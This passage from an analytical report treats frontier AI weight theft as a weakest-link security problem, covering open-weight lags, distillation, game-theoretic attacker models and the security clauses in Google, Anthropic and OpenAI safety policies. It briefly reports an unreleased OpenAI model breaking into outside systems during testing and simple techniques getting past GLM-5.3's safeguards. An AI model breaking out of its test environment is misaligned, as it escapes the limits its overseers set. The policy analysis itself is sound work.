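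The estimates are closer together for hacking ability, which makes theft most worrying in the short run. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AISI puts GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. AISI's earlier internal estimates put open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind in October.

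The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month lag in areas such as cybersecurity. It cites Anthropic's finding that the same model, GLM-5.3, could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview had five months earlier. A five-month lag is not very different from one of six to seven months, given how uncertain these measurements are. Either way, someone who steals a leading public model gets capabilities that will be free to download in well under a year.

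The lag could also grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind because of chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. The committee mentions reports that China has considered restricting foreign access to its best models, which would have a similar effect outside China. If the three developers in the example were 12, 9 and 6 months ahead, the expected loss would rise from 3.1 to 4.6 months. Securing C would then cut the loss by 17% instead of 12%, because C would be further ahead of what a thief could get without stealing.

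### Unreleased models

Public scores leave out models that the companies haven't released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a November Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) describes a debate inside both companies, where many employees no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be released safely. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) relays the Axios finding that both companies have unreleased models far stronger than their public ones.

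It is hard to tell how many months "far stronger" represents. In its August risk report, Anthropic described its internal model as only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Both descriptions may be right, since they are three months apart and may refer to different models. Employees worried about a model may also have seen behaviour that a test score doesn't capture.

Suppose two developers have internal models 6 months ahead of their public ones, and the third has no such lead. Leads of 7, 7 and 5 months then become 13, 13 and 5. The expected loss rises from 3.2 to 5.3 months, and securing the trailing developer now cuts it by only 12%. Securing one of the two leaders cuts it by 36%, and securing both cuts it by 81%. Security at the two leaders would matter much more than their public scores suggest, but neither could protect the most advanced capability alone.

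Holding back a model because it is dangerous also makes it more attractive to steal, since a thief may be the only outsider who has it. Withholding it therefore protects the public only to the extent that the company keeps the weights secure.

### Distillation and open release

A company can try distillation, training its own model on a rival's answers, instead of stealing the rival's weights. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had done this to American models, using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to hide their identities. The committee believes much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities obtained this way.

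Distillation reduces what a thief gains from stealing weights, because the thief could have obtained part of the capability without them. If distillation brings the freely available alternative 3 months closer to every developer's model, the leads in the first example fall from 9, 6 and 3 months to 6, 3 and 0, and the expected loss from theft falls from 3.1 to 1.7 months. Securing C's weights then no longer reduces the loss, while securing A's cuts the remaining loss by 64%.

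The same thing happens if C publishes its model, but publishing doesn't make the public safer. Everyone then has the 3 months that C had been protecting, whether or not any thief succeeds. Counting those 3 months as lost, the total expected loss rises from 3.1 months to 4.7.

How much capability distillation can copy is disputed. Brundage thinks people sometimes overstate it. He points out that R1 did worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests, even if DeepSeek partly distilled it from OpenAI's o1, which he had not seen anyone prove. Open-weight models also still lag the frontier by four to ten months, which suggests that distillation has limits. If it copied everything, developers who used it heavily should be much closer.

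Distillation also requires access to the model's answers, so outsiders can't distil a model that only the company's staff can use unless they break in or have inside help. A distiller must pay for training, and the resulting imitation may fail on tasks the distiller's questions didn't cover. Someone who steals the weights gets the entire model at once and can modify it directly. Brundage adds that an attacker may want the weights when the choice of base model (the model before its later rounds of training) matters a lot.

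Stopping distillation has a weak-link problem of its own. If several public models are about equally good, a distiller can collect answers from whichever company checks its customers least. Brundage also notes that it seems hard to defend against distillation without making the product less useful. A company that tightened its checks alone might therefore lose honest customers to a rival without stopping the capability from spreading.

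### Training methods and other secrets

Stolen weights give a thief only one model, and open-weight models eventually catch up with it. A stolen training method can be useful for longer, because a thief with enough chips can use it to train the next model too. The developer that is ahead probably has the most valuable methods, especially if it has used them to train an internal model that nobody else can match. A thief who could get only C's methods might learn little that others in the industry didn't already know.

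Methods are also much harder to protect than model weights, because engineers who change employers take the methods with them. The weights of a large model take up terabytes, so a data centre can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves, and almost nobody needs a copy of them to do their job. Brundage therefore doubts that companies can afford to protect most of their algorithmic secrets, but thinks they can protect the weights of their most capable models.

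Securing the leader's weights can preserve its lead for only a limited time, because rivals may learn its methods from former employees or work them out independently, and then train similar models. If those rivals have weaker security, a thief can steal the capability from them a few months later. The need for computing power slows this spread, since methods are of little use without the chips to apply them. A thief with few chips therefore has more to gain from stealing weights, which need no further training, than from stealing methods.

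### How much time the leader's security buys

A developer that is ahead can use the time before others catch up to let defenders look for vulnerabilities, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. According to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, the company at first gave the model only to trusted defenders because it expected others to develop the same hacking ability before long. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Within five months of the announcement, Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 with similar abilities, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests.

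If attackers had stolen Mythos Preview in April, they would have had the ability when defenders were just getting started. Keeping it secure was therefore valuable, even though the ability became public by September. But finding a vulnerability protects users only once it has been fixed and the fix has reached them. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 worked backwards from published fixes that hadn't yet reached Firefox users. It built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each.

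Anthropic was also not far ahead of OpenAI. Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch AI's hacking index, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 162. Both were above the 160 that GLM-5.3 reached in September, so a thief who stole GPT-5.5 in the spring would have had a better hacking model than anyone could download in the autumn. Anthropic's security alone could protect that head start for only a few weeks, until OpenAI had a model nearly as good.

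Securing one developer can reduce the risk of theft more when that developer is ahead. Suppose A develops a dangerous capability now, B does so in 3 months and C in 6, and an open-weight model with the capability is released in 9. Each developer that has the capability runs a 5% risk of theft per month. The chance that a thief gets the capability before the open release is 60%. If A is completely secure, no theft can happen in the first 3 months, and the overall chance falls to 37%. If all three had developed the capability now, securing A would only reduce the chance from 75% to 60%.

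The leader's security is therefore most valuable when its rivals are well behind and people can use the extra months to prepare. It is less valuable when a poorly protected rival is about to catch up. Security can also slow the leader's research, and how much that matters depends on the size of the lead. In the first example, a security programme that slowed A's research by 3 months would erase its lead over B, unless B accepted a similar delay.

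Protecting the best model means securing every developer with a realistic chance of taking the lead, which in late 2026 includes at least Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The strongest protections could take years to put in place, while the top position on Epoch AI's index changed within weeks in late 2026. If only the current leader were protected, another company could easily have the best model by the time the work was finished.

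## What changes when the attacker can choose its target?

The calculations so far assumed that a developer's chance of being robbed didn't depend on how well its rivals protected themselves. But a thief with limited staff and time may look over all the developers and then attack the one that seems easiest to rob.

Suppose five developers have equally good models and a thief can make one attempt a year, with a 20% chance of success against any of them. (The 20% used earlier was each developer's yearly chance of a theft, not the chance that an attempt succeeds.) The thief has no reason to prefer any of the five, so each has a 4% chance of losing its model in a given year, and the chance that one of the models is stolen is 20%.

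Now the developers improve their security one after another. Each improvement cuts the chance of a successful attack on that developer from 20% to 5%. A theft costs the robbed developer $2 billion, as in the first example.

| Developers already at 5% | Chance of a leak | Risk to the next developer, before and after its own cut | What the cut saves that developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% to 0 | $80 million a year |
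| 1 | 20% | 5% to 0 | $100 million |
| 2 | 20% | 6.7% to 0 | $133 million |
| 3 | 20% | 10% to 0 | $200 million |
| 4 | 20% | 20% to 1% | $380 million |
| 5 | 5% | | |

If four of the five developers cut a thief's chance of success from 20% to 5%, the chance of a leak is still 20%, because the thief targets the fifth. It drops to 5% only when the fifth makes the same cut. If the thief picked a target at random, the first four cuts would lower the chance of a leak to 8%. The attacker's choice therefore makes the least secure developer determine the overall risk, as the lowest dyke did on Hirshleifer's island, where the cause was the way water behaves.

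### Displacement

Economists use the term "displacement" for an attacker's move from a well-protected target to a less protected one. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, where the chance of attack is fixed, one party's protection makes the others safer, but displacement reverses this externality. In the one-attempt example, the first developer's $80 million saving comes entirely at its rivals' expense, since the risk to each of the other four rises from 4% to 5%. People outside the five developers become safer only when the last developer cuts its own risk.

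Displacement also puts pressure on developers that haven't yet improved their security. The same cut is worth nearly five times as much to the last developer to make it as to the first. A developer that wouldn't pay $90 million to go first would pay it once its rivals had improved.

All this assumes that the thief can tell which developer is the softest, which is harder while developers keep their security levels private.

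### Too much spending and too little protection

Suppose the cut from 20% to 5% costs each developer $75 million a year. Every developer buys it whatever the others do, because it is always worth at least $80 million to that developer. Together they spend $375 million, but their expected losses fall by only $300 million (15% of $2 billion). They would have been better off if none of them had bought it, but a developer that dropped out alone would lose by it, because the thief would then target that developer.

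The same spending is a bargain for society. If a theft also costs outsiders $10 billion, they save $1.5 billion a year.

Suppose the chance would fall from 5% to 1% if each developer spent another $75 million. The first developer to do so would save only $20 million, so nobody starts. If all five did, developers and outsiders would together save an expected $480 million a year, at a cost of $375 million. The developers are therefore spending more than is good for them as a group but less than is good for everyone. They compete to avoid being the softest target because they want to avoid the private loss, but they ignore most of the shared harm.

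Lou and Vorobeychik, in *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi-Defender Security Games*, find the same race in a general model. Each of n defenders guards a target worth v and chooses the probability of protecting it, with full protection costing c. The attacker strikes the target least likely to be protected. If all the defenders choose the same probability below 100%, any of them can gain by going slightly higher and sending the attacker elsewhere. The only possible equilibrium is therefore for everyone to protect fully, and it exists if v is at least c. Full protection is worthwhile for the group only if v is at least nc. If full protection cost $1 billion per developer and a successful attack cost its target $2 billion, five developers would spend $5 billion in all to prevent a single $2 billion loss.

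If the cost of protecting a target, c, is more than v, there is no equilibrium. In the closest approximation to one, each defender protects its target with probability v/c, which is still more protection than is best for the group. Full protection is harder to sustain when each defender has several targets. A developer that kept copies of its weights at four data centres would have to guard all four, and full protection would be an equilibrium only if v were at least 4c.

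*Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) studies a similar game in which the attacker goes for the weakest target. Players spend more than the social optimum in almost all parameter settings. Grossklags and colleagues attribute this to each player trying to stay just above the lowest level of protection.

These models include only the defenders' losses. *Global terrorism* (Sandler and Siqueira, 2006) comes closer to separating private loss from shared harm, though it models countries rather than developers. A country spends too much on deterring attacks that would damage only its interests at home, and too little when the terrorism is global. Pre-emption, meaning action against the terrorists themselves, reduces the threat to every country, and countries usually do too little of it. A developer that helps to expose a hacking group is in a similar position, since its rivals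 benefit without contributing.

### How well the attacker can aim

An attacker can't rank the developers perfectly. *Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016) allows for this by making precise targeting costly. Each party chooses q, its chance of resisting an infection, at a cost c(q). The attacker sees these choices, then chooses its probability of striking each party. Concentrating on one party costs more than spreading the attack evenly, and θ measures how much more. An infection can then spread between connected parties that fail to resist it.

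When the attacker can choose its target, one party's protection affects the others in two ways. It helps them by stopping infections from spreading through that party, but it also makes the attacker more likely to strike them instead. If the attack is random, only the first effect exists, and the parties invest too little. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that parties with equivalent positions in the network still invest too little if θ is 1 or more, because the attacker then aims poorly.

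The theorem gives two conditions for overinvestment. The slope of the marginal cost, c″(q), times θ must exceed the number of parties n at every q, and θ must be at most (n−1)/n² times the value of q at which marginal cost reaches 1/n. As printed, the two conditions can't both hold. The first implies that marginal cost reaches 1/n before q reaches θ/n², so the second would require θ to be smaller than itself.

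Overinvestment can still happen. In their example with two connected parties, each chooses a q of 0.66, although 0.63 would be best for the pair. (The costs stated in the example imply that each would choose about 0.71, so the excess is larger.) Working through the two-party case directly gives a simpler condition, which is that the parties overinvest if θ is less than half the optimal q. In the example, θ is 0.08 and half the optimal q is 0.32. The theorem is therefore weak support for a general claim about overinvestment, but the mechanism is sound when the attacker can easily choose its target.

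For AI developers the shared harm matters too. Suppose the thief's chance of choosing a developer is proportional to the k-th power of the chance that an attack there would succeed. If k is 0, the thief picks at random. If k is 2, a developer that is twice as easy to rob is four times as likely to be the target. As before, let ℓ be the private loss to the robbed developer and h the loss that each developer suffers from any theft. When n equal developers each choose how much to spend, they spend more than is best for them as a group if

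kℓ > nh

and less if nh is larger. Extra spending by one developer shifts a loss in proportion to kℓ/n onto each rival and spares each rival a loss in proportion to h.

With five developers, k = 2, and ℓ = $2 billion, the two effects balance when h is $800 million. Suppose h is only $100 million and outsiders again lose $10 billion. Suppose also that each unit of effort costs $100 million, and that x units multiply the original 20% chance of success by e^(−x).

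| Outcome | Spending per developer | Chance of a leak | Developers' total cost | Total cost including outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the developers | 0 | 20% | $500 million | $2.50 billion |
| Equilibrium | $75 million | 9.4% | $612 million | $1.55 billion |
| Best for society | $161 million | 4% | $905 million | $1.30 billion |

When models are nearly equal, h is large. In the earlier example, with a private loss of 10 and a shared loss of 40, the developers would overspend only if k exceeded 20. They would then be competing hard not to be the easiest target, and even a slight difference in security would decide where the thief went. So overspending on security is probably not the main danger among the leading AI companies.

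### One defender against one attacker

Another group of models lets the attacker decide how hard to attack as well as where. In Varian's model, the simplest of these, the chance of failure depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. Varian compares each side's cost per unit of effort with what it stands to gain. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to make its maximum effort.

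The first of these results holds only for attackers with limited means. In the formula used earlier, a defender with a stake of 10 and a cost of 1 per unit of effort chooses 2.30 units, which leaves a 10% chance of failure. An attacker with a stake of 5 and the same cost gets 0.5 by doing nothing, and a small attack would cost it more than it gained. But an attack of 2.30 units would cancel the defence and leave the attacker with 2.7 after costs. The attacker would give up only if it couldn't manage more than about 1.3 units. That limit might apply to a criminal gang, but probably not to a large intelligence agency.

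When there are several targets, an attacker needs to take only one of them, so the defender has to hold them all. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, find that a large number of targets reduces the defender's expected payoff to zero, even if the defender has an advantage at each one, and that the defender sometimes surrenders without a fight. In their model, each side's chance of winning a target equals its share of the resources spent there, so even a small attack might succeed, and the attacker's best plan is to attack every target.

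Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, assume instead that whoever commits more force to a target always wins it. The attacker then strikes at most one target, choosing both the target and the amount of force at random. The defender randomises too, because the attacker could easily beat a fixed defence by committing slightly more force. One good strategy is to give every target the same randomly chosen level of defence. A second attack would then add nothing, because it could succeed only if the attacker's strongest attack did too.

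*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) presents a version called a General Lotto game, in which each side has a fixed budget but only has to stay within it on average. The defender does exactly as well as if it had one target and the attacker's budget were multiplied by the number of targets. To have a 90% chance of holding one target, the defender needs five times the attacker's budget, and to have the same chance of holding five targets, it needs 25 times the attacker's budget.

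The table compares the three models for five targets. In the first two models, the sides differ in how much they have at stake, and in the third they differ in their budgets.

| Model | Targets attacked | Attacker's chance of success if the sides are equal | If the defender has ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Konrad | All five | 92% | 38% |
| Kovenock and Roberson | One at most | 90% | 25% |
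| Paarporn and Marden | One | 90% | 25% |

In Kovenock and Roberson's model, the defender's success in the last column comes partly from deterrence, since the attacker doesn't attack half the time. With equal stakes, the defender leaves all five targets unguarded 80% of the time.

All three models have a single defender who cares about every target. This assumption fits a government protecting five companies better than it fits the companies. A government could spread protection evenly and would gain nothing by diverting a thief from one developer to another. But it would still need far more resources than the attacker, or far more at stake.

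Whether real attackers concentrate on one target depends partly on psychology. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, had 96 students play two kinds of contest with four targets. When the higher bid always won, attackers bid on at most one target 81% to 89% of the time, close to the prediction. When a higher bid only improved the odds of winning, they should have attacked all four targets, but they did so only 24% to 32% of the time and attacked at most one in more than half the rounds. Attacking fewer than four cost them money, once the heaviest overspenders are excluded. Kovenock and colleagues think the students found it natural to concentrate on one target because one success was enough to win. Professional hackers may make this mistake less often, since they have more practice and more to lose.

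### Attackers who try every developer

A thief that can attack all five developers does not need to choose among them. The next table assumes that the thief attacks the least secure developers first and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Developers attacked | All five at 20% | Four at 5%, one at 20% | All five at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 36% | 24% | 10% |
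| 3 | 49% | 28% | 14% |
| 5 | 67% | 35% | 23% |

If the thief can make only one attempt, the first four developers' improvements do not reduce the chance of a leak. They reduce it by 12 percentage points with two attempts and by 32 with five. In the last row, the thief attacks every developer however well the others protect themselves, so one developer's security no longer diverts attacks to its rivals. The earlier formula for the chance of at least one theft then applies again.

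Little public evidence shows which of these rows fits state-backed groups. There is no confirmed theft of a frontier developer's weights on record, so outsiders can't see which company a state chose or how many it tried first. A state might also prefer a well-protected developer with a better model to a less protected one with a worse model.

The indirect evidence suggests that attackers would target several companies. The TanStack malware reached both OpenAI and Mistral without its makers having to choose between them, although nobody has linked that attack to a state. Anthropic found that attackers of every class now use largely autonomous AI, which suggests that each extra attempt takes less effort than it used to. An intelligence service that badly wanted a frontier model would have good reason to try several developers at once, since failing at one would do it little harm and each might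 hold different secrets. Displacement is probably a bigger concern with criminals, who have fewer people and can make money from many other targets.

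## What do developers' own policies say about matching each other's security?

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, counts twelve AI developers that have published a policy on what they will do when their models become dangerous. Typically, the company names some dangerous abilities and the protection that a model with each ability would need. Google and Anthropic also discuss how their own protection should depend on other developers', so a rival can read these two policies as statements of strategy.

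### Google's matching clause

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, uses RAND's scale and adds a level of its own.

| What the model can do | Security that Google recommends |
|---|---|
| Give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, major cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation | SL2+, which is SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-funded groups other than states |
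| Speed up AI development well beyond its historical pace | SL3 |
| Replace any Google team working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost | SL4 |

Google describes these security measures as the minimum for the whole field. It writes that they would be "of limited social utility" if only some developers applied them, and that the whole field must adopt SL4.

Google can accept a model's security if it reaches the recommended level. Google may also judge a lower level adequate, and its example is security that matches or exceeds what other developers apply to models with similar capabilities or risks.

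Google's rule requires at least the lower of the recommended security level and the level used for comparable models. This is very close to the best response in the weakest-link game, where each party chooses the lower of its own preferred level and the lowest effort among the others.

The rule doesn't specify what m is when the other developers' security levels differ. Suppose the recommended level is SL4 and Google has two rivals, one at SL3 and one at SL2. Google needs only SL2 if matching the weaker rival is enough (the lenient reading), but SL3 if it has to match the stronger one (the strict reading). Suppose instead that all three developers adopt the rule and start at SL3, SL3 and SL2. On the lenient reading, the two at SL3 could drop to SL2. On the strict reading, the third would have to rise to SL3, but none would have to reach SL4. On either reading, all three could also comply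 at SL1, just as any common level up to a certain point is an equilibrium in the weakest-link game.

The rule only sets a minimum, though, and Google notes its actual security may often be higher. Google also raised the level for misuse risks to SL2+ in April 2026. The framework relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability, according to the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, so outsiders would have trouble telling whether Google had ever used the matching clause.

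Google suggests that security is of limited use to society if only one developer has it. That is true if a thief makes a single attempt on the least secure developer, but it is too pessimistic if thieves try several developers. In the earlier example of five developers, one developer's protection removed only a small share of the total risk, but its benefit to society was still about ten times its cost.

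Google may also recommend less security for a model whose capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker protection, since extra security would have less benefit. This resembles RAND's advice to ask whether comparable capabilities are available elsewhere, but a poorly protected model may not be stolen, and extra security at Google would lose its benefit only if theft of the rival's model were almost certain. Under this clause, two developers could each cite the other's weak security as a reason to relax their own, even though neither's model had been stolen.

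For now, the clause matters mainly for models that can do AI research. The reviews reported in December put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, which is probably above SL2+. Google acknowledges that states might want a model that is very good at hacking, but thinks automated defences and society's ability to adapt make higher security hard to justify. It seems willing to accept some risk that a capable state will steal such a model, whatever its rivals do.

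### Anthropic's plans and recommendations

Anthropic used to make a firmer promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original 2023 version included a promise to pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place in time.

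Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4 since July), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while the others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for.

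The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include security at roughly SL4, which Anthropic thinks developers will probably need in two cases: when a model can substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and when AI can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic's own plan for the second case includes ambitious research into stopping the best-resourced attackers, and logging all critical development work so that AI can search the logs for security threats. Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

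The security a developer needs also depends on who might steal its model weights. Anthropic would set the requirement by the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, so developers inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats. This makes sense for the shared harm, because a rival under the same rules would have to handle a stolen model safely. But a rival could still steal for profit, and could lose the stolen copy to someone else. Excluding rivals would also lower the requirement only modestly unless governments joined the regime, since SL4 is meant to defend against state-backed attackers.

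### Three scenarios involving competitors

An appendix to Anthropic's policy contains commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Scenario | Evidence required | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it can or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
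| Competitors are careful | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

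The first commitment fits the earlier result that a leader's security is worth a lot on its own. The second resembles the airlines' situation when screening cost 185 and each was willing to screen if the other did. Under the third, one developer's improvement could spread to Anthropic even if no other developer made it.

None of the three covers the case that worries people most, in which several developers have highly capable models and at least one is careless. Anthropic would still have its own plan, and it says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but it has not promised to do so.

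The evidence may also be hard to get. Suppose Anthropic had four relevant competitors and was 90% sure that each was careful. If its doubts were independent, it would be only 66% sure that all four were. Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to know which scenario applies.

Uncertainty therefore has different effects under the two companies' rules. Google starts from the recommended level and needs a reason to accept less, while Anthropic starts from its own plan and has to do more only if it has evidence about competitors. Google's rule looks stricter in this respect, but Google can decide for itself whether it has a good enough reason.

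Anthropic has to explain itself more publicly. If it concludes that the industry is imposing a high level of risk, and defends going ahead partly by arguing that its own contribution is small, it must discuss how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must approve the risk report. Anthropic can still use its rivals as an excuse, but these requirements make it harder to do so quietly.

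### Anthropic reaches its threshold

These clauses became relevant in practice on 10 November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US regulators that day that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met when AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Anthropic based its decision on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold.

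An outside review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had already found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the line by mid-July, although it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Zinner adds that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, just short of a doubling, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the line.

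Anthropic's recommendations imply that the industry needs security of roughly SL4 now or soon, and the reported reviews put Anthropic about one level lower. The commitments on delay probably don't require it to stop and close the gap. It would struggle to show that no competitor will soon have a similar model, because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is also at the top of Epoch AI's index. It would also struggle to show that all its competitors are careful, because the same reviews gave OpenAI the same low rating.

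Anthropic says it is still evaluating what meeting the threshold implies, so it may do more than its policy requires. But the policy as written gives Anthropic the most freedom when its close competitors are also poorly protected, which appears to be the case now.

### OpenAI's changes since August

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

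OpenAI's rule differs slightly from matching. If OpenAI were at SL3 and a rival at SL1, OpenAI could relax its requirements only to a level above SL1, whereas the lenient reading of Google's rule would allow a drop to SL1. Two equally careful developers also couldn't use OpenAI's rule to lower their standards together, because neither would be less protective than the other. Both could still lower their standards if a third developer were careless.

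eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI began preparing another version of the framework in August, after one of its unreleased models got into outside systems during a test. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and tightened network access and permissions across its research systems. It estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

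In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking, which calls for stronger safeguards. Later that month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework for this.

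OpenAI has also asked for rules that would apply to all developers. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to require developers, and the companies that host or use their models, to secure the systems they control. In a December post, summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI's leaders argue that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind competitors, and that all developers should have to show adequate safeguards at agreed levels of capability.

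A shared rule is the right remedy if OpenAI is in something like the prisoner's dilemma, where reassurance alone does not work. But the first check OpenAI proposes tests how well people can monitor a model, and a company could pass it while its weights were still easy to steal. Supporting a future rule also requires little of a company until the rule takes effect.

### Do conditional commitments excuse delay?

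Critics think clauses like these let a company delay expensive protection as long as it can find a less careful competitor. Defenders answer that a company acting alone pays the full cost of protection, gains little safety and may lose its lead.

Anthropic's recent decisions show roughly how much one company can achieve. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company is holding back its latest model, limiting staff use of it, and may delay it again if safeguards aren't good enough by January. Anthropic will also try waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to help train future ones.

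The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates that the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland describes it as a delay to a training run, while CyberScoop describes a delayed release. Two-week waits throughout the period of rapid progress would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A 60- to 90-day wait of the kind that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require would push it back by about two months.

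These figures come from an uncertain model and are about the speed of progress, not theft. They support the defenders' point that one company's sacrifice has a limited effect. But Lifland calls the two-week wait "non-negligible" and wants longer waits, so a small effect doesn't necessarily justify doing nothing.

The danger of losing the lead is harder to judge. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run in August, yet its GPT-6 Astra shared the top score on Epoch AI's index in October. This is weak evidence that a pause need not be ruinous, because Astra already existed by the time OpenAI described it on 1 September, and the pause may have affected only later models.

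Another complaint is that Anthropic broke its promises. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the company's decision to drop its pause pledge in a post published the same day, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He points out that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. In the comments on the LessWrong version of the post, a critic recalled that Anthropic employees had nearly always presented the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

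Both can be right, since a policy may contain an exit clause that staff rarely mention. The clause matters more to other developers than what staff say, because a company that will spend on security only if its rivals do needs to believe that they will keep spending. A promise that rivals can withdraw when competition gets tougher gives it little reassurance.

A developer can also weaken an unconditional promise. In May 2025, while the pause pledge was still in force, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It said that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risks the standard addressed, and it did not cite competitors. Critics who want the old pledge back would therefore also need someone outside Anthropic to decide when the company had met the standard.

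The policies' wording gives some support to critics' fear that the least careful developer will set the level, especially if Google's clause is read leniently. So far, though, the companies have not simply dropped to the lowest level among them. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted delays that no competitor imposed on them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also records that the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards almost three months early.

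Most of these efforts address misuse by customers or misbehavior by models. Either kind of failure embarrasses the company immediately, as the break-ins during testing did in the summer. If a state secretly copies the weights, the company may not be embarrassed at all, so its willingness to delay a release over misuse is weaker evidence of what it would give up to reach SL4.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful company can put pressure on the rest. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few recruits mention it. He thinks the effect is strongest when Anthropic is in the lead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

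Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a poor bargain. He thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low for rivals to gain much by copying them, while Anthropic's speed encourages everyone to race. Hiring pressure is also likely to work less well for the security of weights than for practices the public can see, because a recruit can read a published risk report but probably can't tell whether one company is at SL2 and another at SL3.

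## How do people behave in experiments with weakest-link games?

Companies that match one another, as Google's policy allows, could settle at strong or weak security. Hirshleifer and Varian expected people to reach the best equilibrium because everybody prefers it. Economists have tested this by paying people, mostly students, to play weakest-link games in a laboratory.

### Group size

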